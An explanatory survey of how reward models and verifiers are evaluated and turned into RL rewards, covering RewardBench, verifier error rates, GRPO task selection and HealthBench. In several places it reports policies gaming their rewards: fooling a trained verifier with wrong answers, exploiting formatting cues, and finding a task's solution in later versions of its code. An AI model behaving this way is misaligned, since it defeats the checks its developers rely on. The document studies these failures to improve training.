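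Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Some of that drop comes from having to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four only 73% of the time if its three comparisons were independent (0.9³). Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged about 80% on the five domains other than Ties. It reached 90% when Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) split the same examples into pairs for *R-Align*, a study of judges' reasoning.

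### The same reward models in two uses

Malik and colleagues then tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use. In the first experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model trained only by imitation wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard evaluations. Each of 113 reward models scored the answers, and the team graded the answer that each model scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87.

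That figure depends on the model that wrote the answers. The team tried stronger models, but too many of those models' 16 answers were already correct for the reward models' choices to matter much. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

The second experiment used 17 of the reward models to train the Tulu model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. The table shows six of the 17 results. Its last two columns cover different sets of tasks, so they can't be compared with each other.

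| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu only | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu only, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu with flipped labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

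Nine reward models came from the same model lineage as the policy and were trained on the kind of prompts used in PPO. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. Above a modest RewardBench 2 score, a higher one made no visible difference to the policy's final score.

Policies scored lower when the reward model had a different lineage from the policy or was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17, but produced policies that scored 54.5, 55.8 and 56.4. The difference in lineage is narrow, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct share a Llama base model and differ only in post-training. The drop persisted when the team repeated the Llama runs with a weaker drift penalty. Two Tulu-based reward models trained only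 on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, produced policies that scored 57.0 and 58.5.

In the published scores for all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPO results is 0.72. But Malik and colleagues had deliberately spoiled three of the models by flipping their training labels, and without those three the correlation is −0.72. For the same 14 models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results is still 0.66. A developer who chose the model with the highest RewardBench 2 score would have got the best result from best-of-16 and the worst from PPO. The team therefore advises developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, starting from their own policy, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

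### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which human voters judged the policies. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts: 16,038 choices that Chatbot Arena visitors made between two models' answers, and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 answers that programs marked correct or incorrect.

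To find out which test scores predict training results, the team had nine leading reward models each score 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the reward model's top-scoring answer became the chosen one and an answer of random rank became the rejected one. The team trained a copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs with DPO, then put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena alongside three unaltered models. Over six days, users who couldn't see the models' names cast 12,190 votes.

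The best copy scored 1216 on Arena, compared with 1178 for the model they all started from. Four of the nine scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. Accuracy on the human choices best predicted the outcome, with a correlation of 0.77, but with only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95.

For the benchmark, Frick and colleagues also used each reward model to rank 20 language models and compared the ranking with people's. How closely the two rankings agreed had almost no relation to how well the trained policies did. Frick and colleagues suggest this may be because a ranking merges many preferences into one result per language model, while accuracy is measured on each pair of answers separately.

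Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. Malik and colleagues later found that the two versions of RewardBench agreed less closely on other developers' reward models than on the team's own, which suggests that some developers had tuned their models to the first version. Such tuning could explain the negative correlation.

Preference Proxy Evaluations had an advantage in this comparison because its human choices, most of the training prompts and the final votes all came from Chatbot Arena. The 0.77 is therefore good evidence for testing a reward model on data close to the intended use, but weaker evidence that accuracy on an unrelated test would predict training results equally well.

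### How a wrong score can speed up learning

Part of the trouble with accuracy becomes visible in a policy that chooses from a short list of answers. Give each answer y a number z<sub>y</sub>, its *logit*, and make its probability proportional to e to the power of z<sub>y</sub>. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, each logit changes at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big), \qquad V = \sum_{y}\pi(y)\,r(y)$$

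An answer becomes more likely when its reward is above V, the policy's current average reward, and its probability rises faster the more often the policy already produces it.

Razin and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the rewards for a policy's answers have low variance, however accurately the reward model ranks them, and that a less accurate reward model with more spread can do better. For example, suppose a policy is equally likely to give either of two answers. A reward model that scores them 1 and 0 moves the better answer's logit at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 has the same perfect accuracy but moves the logit at 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, fifty times slower. The variance depends on which answers the policy produces, so the same reward model can suit one policy and not another. GRPO divides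 by the standard deviation of the rewards, which removes the slowdown in the two-answer case but also magnifies any noise in scores that lie close together.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, asked which mistakes in a reward do damage. One of their simulations has a best answer worth 1, a mediocre answer worth 0.8 and bad answers worth −1. A simplified example has one answer of each kind, with illustrative starting probabilities of 5%, 60% and 35% respectively, and compares the true rewards with an altered set in which the mediocre answer also gets −1.

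| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Rate of change | Altered reward | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.041 | 1 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 60% | 0.8 | +0.372 | −1 | −0.060 |
| Bad | 35% | −1 | −0.413 | −1 | −0.035 |

Under the true rewards, the average reward V is 0.18, and the logits of both better answers rise. The mediocre answer's logit rises nine times as fast as the best answer's because the policy produces the mediocre answer twelve times as often. The best answer's probability falls at first. As the policy shifts toward the mediocre answer, V approaches 0.8. The best answer's reward is then only 0.2 above average, and the formula multiplies that difference by the answer's tiny probability, so learning nearly stops. Under the altered rewards, V is −0.90, and only the best answer's logit rises.

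The altered reward ranks two of the three possible pairs correctly and ties the third, so its accuracy is 67% instead of 100%. It still gets the policy to the best answer sooner. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer's starting probability shrinks. Their proof assumes that raising one answer's probability doesn't directly raise the probability of similar answers. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, making it more likely may also make the best one more likely.

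They sort errors into three kinds by their effect on training:

- **Harmful** errors include a top score for a bad answer, which leads to reward hacking. A middling score for a bad answer that the policy often produces can also do harm, by stalling the policy there.
- **Benign** errors include a wrong score that is still below the policy's average, since the answer loses probability anyway. A wrong score for an answer that the policy almost never produces is usually benign too.
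- **Beneficial** errors are low scores for mediocre answers that would otherwise hold the policy back.

The proof about rare answers covers exact gradients and a fixed length of training, and the probability it allows for the wrongly scored answers shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. It therefore doesn't conflict with the earlier example, in which a loophole appears once among 64 sampled answers and gets an advantage of +7.9. GRPO works from small samples and rescales their rewards, so a rare answer that happens to be sampled gets far more weight than its probability would give it.

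Shang and colleagues used the theory to define *harm-aware accuracy*, which doesn't count a misranked example as an error if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average reward on that prompt. Computing it requires some samples from the policy, but this takes little compute compared with a training run. They trained four small language models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement in true reward better than plain accuracy did, and choosing a reward model by it usually led to a larger improvement. However, its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers didn't consistently help.

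Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a much weaker predictor of training results than accuracy on the prompts used for training. Like the results from Tulu and Chatbot Arena, this supports testing a reward model on the prompts and answers it will score in training.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasoning before naming the better answer. Lai and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-8B policy with each of two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies were within a point of each other on three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

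The difference showed up in the written reasons. In one of the paper's examples, a user has frozen during a presentation, and one reply is kind while the other is clinical. A judge correctly picks the kind reply, but gives its bullet points as the reason. The bad reason doesn't affect the result on this pair, but in training a policy can learn to add bullet points to everything, and the judge will reward it.

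To measure this, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each preference, then check whether the judge's explanation contained the same decisive reason. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed the check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Ordinary training, which rewarded only correct verdicts, raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of its correct verdicts that failed the check from 40% to 47%. When the reward also required a matching reason, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29%. Policies averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before training, 59.1 after training with the original Qwen3-14B, 59.4 with the version rewarded only for verdicts, and 61.7 with the version also rewarded for reasons.

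Verdict accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policies, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. The share of examples with both a correct verdict and a matching reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this contrast comes from one judge, RRM-32B. The comparison appears to cover seven judges, and without RRM-32B the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for verdicts alone and 0.81 to 0.92 for verdicts with reasons, so checking the reasons still helps, but by much less. The other six judges are all Qwen3 models, like the policy, so a lineage effect like the one seen with Tulu could explain part of RRM-32B's failure. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and checked the answers against them, which gives an advantage to judges that reason like Gemini.

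### Where the findings conflict

The studies agree most clearly that bad reward models tend to produce bad policies. The policies trained on flipped labels did badly. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a paper on a family of reasoning models built at NVIDIA, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that reward models with low RewardBench scores typically produced poor policies, but the highest scorer did not always produce the best one. They suspect that score differences above 90% are a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness.

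Wang and colleagues' own comparison of model sizes is more favourable to the benchmark. They trained reward models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same data, and RewardBench scores rose with size from 92.0 to 95.2. They then used these reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest reward model gave the best result on ArenaHard with *style control*, a correction for length and formatting. The policy trained with the smallest reward model did much better without the correction than with it, because it had learned to write longer answers. Frick and colleagues found no such advantage for size, as their largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-ranked of nine policies. But the nine reward models came from different developers with different data, whereas Wang and colleagues changed little except the size.

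The NVIDIA results also limit the advice about lineage. The 72-billion-parameter reward model came from Qwen2.5 Instruct, while the main policies came from Qwen3 base models with separate post-training, yet RLHF still improved nearly every benchmark. Perhaps a large enough reward model can still score unfamiliar answers well enough. The two teams agree about prompts. Wang and colleagues found that RLHF was often unstable when its prompts were unlike the reward model's training data, so they took the RLHF prompts from that data.

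Studies disagree most sharply on whether accuracy predicts training results at all, with correlations ranging from 0.77 for Frick and colleagues to below 0.4 for Shang and colleagues. Differences in training method may explain this. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, the reward models picked from 16 answers that the starting model had already written, and DPO then trained on those fixed picks. This is close to best-of-16, where accuracy also predicted results well. In the experiments with PPO and similar methods, the policy kept producing new answers in response to the reward, and a test on a fixed set of answers is a weaker guide to how a reward model will score new ones. No study has yet run the same reward models through both DPO and PPO to check this explanation.

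A result from *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points the other way. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs in which the chosen answer meets one user's wishes and the rejected answer ignores them. The best model reached 75.94% in its strongest domain, even though the main test gave the models no information about the user. General quality may explain part of that score, since human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful. The benchmark predicted PPO results slightly better than best-of-16 results, with rank correlations of 0.37 and 0.26 respectively, both higher than those of two rival personalised benchmarks. But the comparison covers only six reward models and a policy with half a billion parameters, and a rank correlation across six models must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

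## How is a benchmark with checkable answers turned into a reward?

A benchmark whose answers a program can check already has prompts and a verifier that returns a number, which is most of what reinforcement learning needs. Developers usually keep the scoring rule and replace the tasks. The whole conversion goes roughly like this:

1. Collect tasks of the same kind that are not the test items.
2. Fix the prompt format, including how the model should mark its final answer.
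3. Write code that extracts this answer.
4. Check it against a reference, a test or a rule.
5. Decide whether a partly correct answer earns anything.
6. Drop the tasks that are too easy or too hard for the policy.
7. Sample many answers to each remaining task and train on the scores.
8. Read some of the answers that scored well, to see whether they deserved it.

### The benchmark's own training split

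Older benchmarks often come with a training split, a separate set of problems from the same source as the test. For RLVR in 2024, the *Tulu 3* team used 7,473 training problems from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and 7,500 from the competition benchmark MATH. They added 14,973 prompts with checkable constraints like those in the benchmark IFEval. The team began each maths prompt with the worked examples used in the evaluation, and extracted answers the same way as in the evaluation. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one 0, and an answer that hit the length limit before finishing received a penalty of 10. In experiments on GSM8K alone, the policy went through the training problems about 13 times.

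| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 87.6 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 42.0 | 43.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| IFEval | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| Average of 12 evaluations | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

The gains are small and mostly confined to the three targeted benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the other nine scores fell by a combined 1.6 points. Some runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K but tended to do worse on other benchmarks. The team chose the final 8B checkpoint by its MATH and IFEval scores, which slightly inflates those two gains. A weaker starting model could reach the same training reward as a stronger one but usually got a lower test score, so the training reward could not replace testing.

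If a benchmark has no training split, a developer can make one. In *PIPER*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write installation scripts for software projects, using a benchmark of 329 code repositories. They trained on 228, held out 96 and dropped five for technical reasons. They gave the model no reference solutions during training and found no strong sign of memorisation. The drawback is that only 96 repositories remain as a clean test.

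### New tasks on the benchmark's pattern

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs. Each task consists of a bug report from GitHub, the project's code at the time, and tests that the human fix passed. The 2,294 test tasks come from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench also has a training split of 19,008 tasks, but these lack the installed software needed to run the tests, so they can't be used to score a new attempt.

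*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used SWE-bench's extraction script on other projects to collect 64,689 candidate tasks from 358 repositories. Making the tasks runnable was harder than collecting them. The team concentrated on 11 repositories and kept a task only if the human fix passed more tests than the original code did. This left 2,438 tasks and took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time.

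Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reversed the order. They installed each project once, then inserted bugs using language models and simple code-rewriting rules. They kept each bug that made at least one previously passing test fail, and had a language model write the bug report. This produced about 50,000 tasks from 128 projects, none of which are among the 12 in SWE-bench. The work cost $1,360 and took one author about 20 hours.

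In their main experiments, both teams used the tests to filter training data rather than as a reward for reinforcement learning. Stronger models attempted the tasks, and the teams fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the attempts that passed. With 491 such attempts, SWE-Gym raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 tasks, from 7.0% to 20.6%. SWE-smith reached 40.2% with 5,016 attempts. Models have improved greatly since, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Environment builders told Barber and Denain that this kind of imitation is also common in industry. It needs only one good attempt per task, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores.

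It isn't clear that the larger set is better per task. Yang and colleagues got 28.2% from 500 SWE-smith attempts, well above SWE-Gym's result with 491, but the two teams used different agent software. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports a more controlled comparison, in which SWE-smith's data gave slightly worse results than SWE-Gym's despite having about twenty times as many tasks. Realism seems to be part of the reason. When Yang and colleagues tested a smaller model, it scored 9.2% after training on bugs that undid a real past change and 5.7% after training on bugs that a language model had inserted on request.

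### Generated tasks

A program can also generate the problems. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 environments, each with a problem generator, a difficulty setting and a verifier. In the simplest, the model sorts a list of numbers, and the lists get longer as the difficulty increases. Many of the environments use problems that are easier to check than to solve. A program can make a Sudoku by blanking cells in a finished grid, then check any answer against the rules. For an integration problem, it can pick a function and differentiate it, and the model has to recover the original from the derivative.

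The difficulty adapts to the policy. Each environment starts at level 0 and adds a harder level whenever the policy solves at least 90% of problems at the current top level. It drops the easiest levels as it adds harder ones.

Zeng and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had over 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and had largely stopped improving. Training on the 400 environments raised its average on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points with more than three times the compute. The two runs differed in both tasks and difficulty control, and the model had nearly exhausted the original data, so the comparison is mainly evidence that fresh tasks help. Other experiments tested difficulty control separately. With a fixed range of difficulty, the policy either outgrew the problems early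 or spent much of its training on problems that taught it little.

*Learning to Build the Environment* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a stronger starting model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Training on either a fixed public dataset or a fixed set of handwritten environments lowered the model's benchmark average, while letting the policy write new environments during training raised it from 72.4 to 74.8. A policy that writes its own verifiers could make them lenient, so each environment must pass automatic tests and three separate reviews before its code is frozen. The same policy does the reviews but earns no reward for its verdicts.

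Automatic tests of an environment miss some faults. *LegoEnv*, which builds simulated office tasks such as paying approved invoices, accepts an environment only if its verifier fails before any work is done and passes after a reference solution. The check for each required change must also fail when some step of the solution is missing. A capable model still failed all eight attempts in 28% of the 4,662 environments that met these conditions. A diagnosis agent found that in 52% of these unsolved environments, the verifier required something that neither the request nor the business rules stated. The reference solution passed because it happened to contain the unstated value. Another 23% had missing or inconsistent data or tools, and 25% were sound but hard. One round of repairs raised the share of solvable environments from 71.6% to 88.3%.

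Even good verifiers don't guarantee that what the policy learns will transfer. In the reinforcement learning run on these environments, the training reward kept rising after the score on an outside benchmark had flattened. According to the paper, this happened because the policy kept fitting the training environments after it had learned whatever would transfer. The gap was visible because the benchmark shares no applications with the training environments, and testing on more environments of the same kind might not have revealed it.

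### Format, extraction and shared code

GSM8K's reference answers are numbers, but a model writes several sentences of reasoning. The prompt tells the model how to mark its answer, usually with the LaTeX command `\boxed`, and a program looks for the mark. *Customizing Benchmarks*, in the documentation for Thinking Machines' training service Tinker, lists what its GSM8K extractor looks for: a boxed answer, then four hash marks, then the words "answer is", and finally the last number in the text. If an answer ends "She makes 18 dollars by selling 9 eggs", the last rule extracts 9 instead of 18. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the choice of extraction method alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points.

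If training and testing use different formats, some of what the policy learns may not show up in the test. Several libraries avoid this by using the same code for both. In Tinker, a benchmark and a training dataset create the same kind of environment object, and the same function runs the model in it. The benchmark averages the resulting rewards, while the trainer uses them to update the weights.

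NVIDIA's *Benchmarks*, a guide to the company's NeMo Gym library, defines a benchmark as an evaluation set-up that combines a training environment's verifier with a fixed set of questions, prompt and number of repeats. One maths verifier, for example, comes with a large training set and also grades answers to the 2024 AIME competition, with 32 attempts per problem. Any change that would affect comparisons requires a new version of the benchmark.

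Prime Intellect's *Verifiers*, another such library, uses each environment for both training and evaluation. Its introductory GSM8K example awards 1 point only if the model's whole final message equals the reference answer, so "The answer is 18" would score 0 even when 18 is correct. Training with the example unchanged would therefore reward the model for replying with only the correct number. The example is only a template, and Prime Intellect's *Overview* now marks the version of the interface it uses as deprecated.

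A benchmark and a reward that share checking code also share its mistakes. These are easier to fix in the benchmark, where Tinker can regrade saved answers with a corrected checker without running the model again. In training, the policy has already changed in response to the wrong grades.

### Wrong rejections and wrong acceptances

A verifier can reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect one. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which describes how to test verifiers before training, measures wrong rejections as a share of all correct answers and wrong acceptances as a share of all incorrect ones.

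When rule-based maths checkers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on a strong model's answers to questions from four training sets. Over 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on a harder set. Their rules can fail to match equivalent answers such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems whose answers are more complicated.

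Many rejections of correct answers have nothing to do with mathematics. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and gave them to four widely used checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on half of them. In its default setting, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Xin also found that one checker accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 1 in 10,000. It accepted 10,001 for 10,000, and every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was larger. These rates apply to Xin's rewrites, and a real policy may write its answers in those forms more or less often.

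Tests for code tend to err the other way, accepting wrong programs, because they cover only some of the ways a program can fail. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, accept 15% of sampled programs that a larger set of tests rejects, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong. When a language model wrote extra tests to repair weak ones, 62% of the new tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

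Building a verifier carefully for a single domain can greatly reduce its errors. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports an audit of 1,200 cases in which the verifier accepted three invalid outputs and rejected six valid ones. All six rejected outputs were correct 3D surfaces that the model had divided into a different mesh of polygons.

To see what the errors do to training, write ρ⁻ for the rate of wrong rejections and ρ⁺ for the rate of wrong acceptances. With a reward of 1 for each accepted answer, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and an incorrect one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is what the policy can learn from:

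$$J = (1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that guesses at random has J = 0. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi's survey includes measured rates for three maths checkers, though they were not all tested on the same answers.

| Checker | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 |
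| Prompted language model | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% | 0.59 |

If errors are random, theory predicts that a smaller J slows learning without changing its direction. Some policies tolerate many such errors. In one study in the survey, a Qwen model trained with the reward flipped for 40% of the questions still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped.

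In practice, a checker's errors are rarely random. On the maths problem where the policy gets three of eight answers right, the checker might reject one of the three because of its unusual format. The benchmark score would then be 25% instead of 37.5%. In GRPO, the two accepted answers would get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six would get −0.58, including the correct one. The policy would learn to avoid that format along with the real mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to answer in Chinese because the checker rejected English.

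Wrong acceptances do more harm if the policy can learn what triggers them, since it can then earn the reward without solving the problem. They do less harm if it can't. In one study, weak MBPP tests inflated the training reward but left held-out accuracy about the same.

Huang and colleagues reduced wrong rejections by using a small language model to recheck every answer that the rules rejected. A policy trained this way averaged 57.3 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 with rules alone, and took about 26% longer to train. However, rechecking can let wrong answers through, and when the team used a verifier specially trained for this job, the policy learned to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

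### Full marks or part marks

Many developers reward correct answers and add a small bonus for following the required format. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) uses a typical GRPO setup on GSM8K, with eight responses per problem. Each response earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can give the small format bonus as much weight as a correct answer. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and only one has the tags. The mean reward is 0.0125 and the standard deviation is about 0.033, so the tagged answer gets an advantage of (0.1 − 0.0125) / 0.033 ≈ +2.65. A lone correct answer in a group with no bonus gets the same advantage. On problems the policy can't yet solve, it therefore learns only format, until all eight answers have the tags and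 the bonus cancels out.

Partial credit helps more when full success is rare. In the benchmark that Kovrigin and colleagues used, an installation script succeeds only if it runs without errors and leaves no unresolved imports, which are references to packages that the computer can't find. The best published success rate was 6.7%. The team's reward gave −1 for no script, 0 for a script that failed to run, and otherwise 1 minus 0.01 for each unresolved import. A script that leaves 20 imports unresolved earns 0.8, though the benchmark counts it as a failure. Running every script in its own container would have been slow and expensive, so they had GPT-4.1 read the scripts and predict the outcome.

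On a second benchmark of 420 other repositories, the original 8-billion-parameter model succeeded at least once in five attempts on 32. Reinforcement learning alone raised this number to 77, imitation of a larger model raised it to 98, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 103. The partial-credit reward clearly improved the model, but the model could have learned most of the same things by imitation.

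### Which tasks can teach the policy anything

Since a group with identical scores teaches the policy nothing under GRPO, a task is useful only if its groups often contain both successes and failures. If the policy passes a task with probability p and makes G independent attempts, they all pass with probability p<sup>G</sup> and all fail with probability (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. The group contains both outcomes with probability

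$$P(\text{mixed}) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

For p = 0.02 and G = 8, that is 1 − 0.02<sup>8</sup> − 0.98<sup>8</sup>, or about 15%. With 64 attempts it is 73%.

| Pass rate | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 98% | 15% | 73% |

The larger group requires eight times as many attempts. Eight groups of eight would also have about a 73% chance of including at least one mixed group, so the total number of attempts matters more than how the developer divides them. Zeng and colleagues' training algorithm discards groups with identical scores and keeps sampling until it has a full batch. At a pass rate of 2%, it would need about 54 attempts on average to get one useful group of eight, compared with 8.5 at 30%.

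The table helps to explain why Barber and Denain's interviewees look for a minimum pass rate of 2 to 3%. At that rate, a mixed group is likely with 64 attempts but unlikely with eight. Their alternative test, at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, is noisier, because a model with a true pass rate of 2% on a task fails all 64 attempts 27% of the time.

One interviewee would discard a task at a pass rate of about 70%, even though, by the formula, mixed groups are as common there as at 30%. The likely reason is that the policy keeps improving, so a task at 70% will soon be too easy, while one at 30% will stay useful longer. Shi and colleagues set their target at 30% instead of 50% for this reason.

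Tasks that the policy never passes may become useful later, and one interviewee suggested including some in the mix. *LegoEnv* did this in its reinforcement learning run. The starting model had solved most of the environments in one to six of eight attempts, but it had never solved 220 of them. Such a task may be impossible, so one founder wanted another person to solve it first, without seeing the answer.

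A bad task wastes the compute used to train on it as well as its purchase price. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly paid or charged $200 to $2,000 per task, though in rare cases complex software tasks reached $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as shared ones. A simulated website costs about $20,000, and a convincing copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. The startup Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, which is more than most of the tasks cost, so saving a few hundred dollars on quality can waste a larger sum in compute.

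A good test item can therefore be a poor training item. Suppose model A solves a problem every time and model B never does. The problem separates the two perfectly, but neither can learn from it with GRPO. A problem that no current model can solve is also useful in a benchmark, because it leaves room to measure later models. Even an impossible problem does limited harm there, because it lowers every model's score by the same small amount. In training, an impossible problem can only reward answers that the checker wrongly accepts, and GRPO would strongly reinforce even one such answer.

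### Reading the answers that scored well

Some of the cases where tests accept wrong answers can be found before training starts. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, checking 16 sampled answers per task predicted where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of these errors. Barber and Denain's interviewees expected to go through many rounds of checking and repair. One described a model that found the solution by looking at later versions of the project's code.

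Reading only high-scoring answers can't reveal correct answers that the checker rejected. In another study from the survey, researchers went through 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct. A sample of the failures is therefore worth reading too, especially on tasks the policy never passes.

One audit isn't enough, because the policy's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier, working without reference answers, that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. That result compares different models rather than following one policy through training, but the same could happen as a policy improves. The survey recommends measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trusted score alongside the reward. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for that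 score, and the gap between its grades and the training reward showed them that the policy was fooling their specially trained verifier.

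## How are benchmarks for open-ended answers turned into rewards?

A program can check whether a sum comes to 77, but there are many good replies to a parent who writes "My baby has a fever", and matching them against one reference answer would mark most of them wrong. The same is true of research reports and essays. Benchmarks for such tasks often use a rubric, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. These criteria are a lot like unit tests, and developers now train models on rubrics much as they do on unit tests.

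### HealthBench as a measuring instrument

The best-known example is HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025. *Dissecting HealthBench*, an analysis of its contents, reports 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, which 262 physicians from 60 countries developed. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. An answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. GPT-4.1 checks which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the total positive points available. If an answer earns 12 of 20 positive points but loses 8, it scores (12 − 8) / 20 = 20%.

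Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 *consensus criteria* recur across many and cover matters such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Physicians graded sample answers on these 34, and their grades serve as a standard for the model grader. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, repeated OpenAI's check of the grader on 3,000 of the graded examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly better than physicians agreed with each other. Its macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, was 0.707, compared with 0.681 for physicians.

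That is a weak standard, because physicians often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that they disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Differences in how strictly physicians grade account for only 2.4% of the variation in the grades, and 82% depends on neither the grader nor the criterion. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. These grades cover only the consensus criteria, so they are weak evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies the far more numerous specific criteria.

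The specific criteria catch errors that general ones miss. When Agnoli and colleagues graded Google's AI Overviews, 93% passed a general criterion against factual errors, but 28% of those made a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had listed in advance.

### Writing criteria for each prompt

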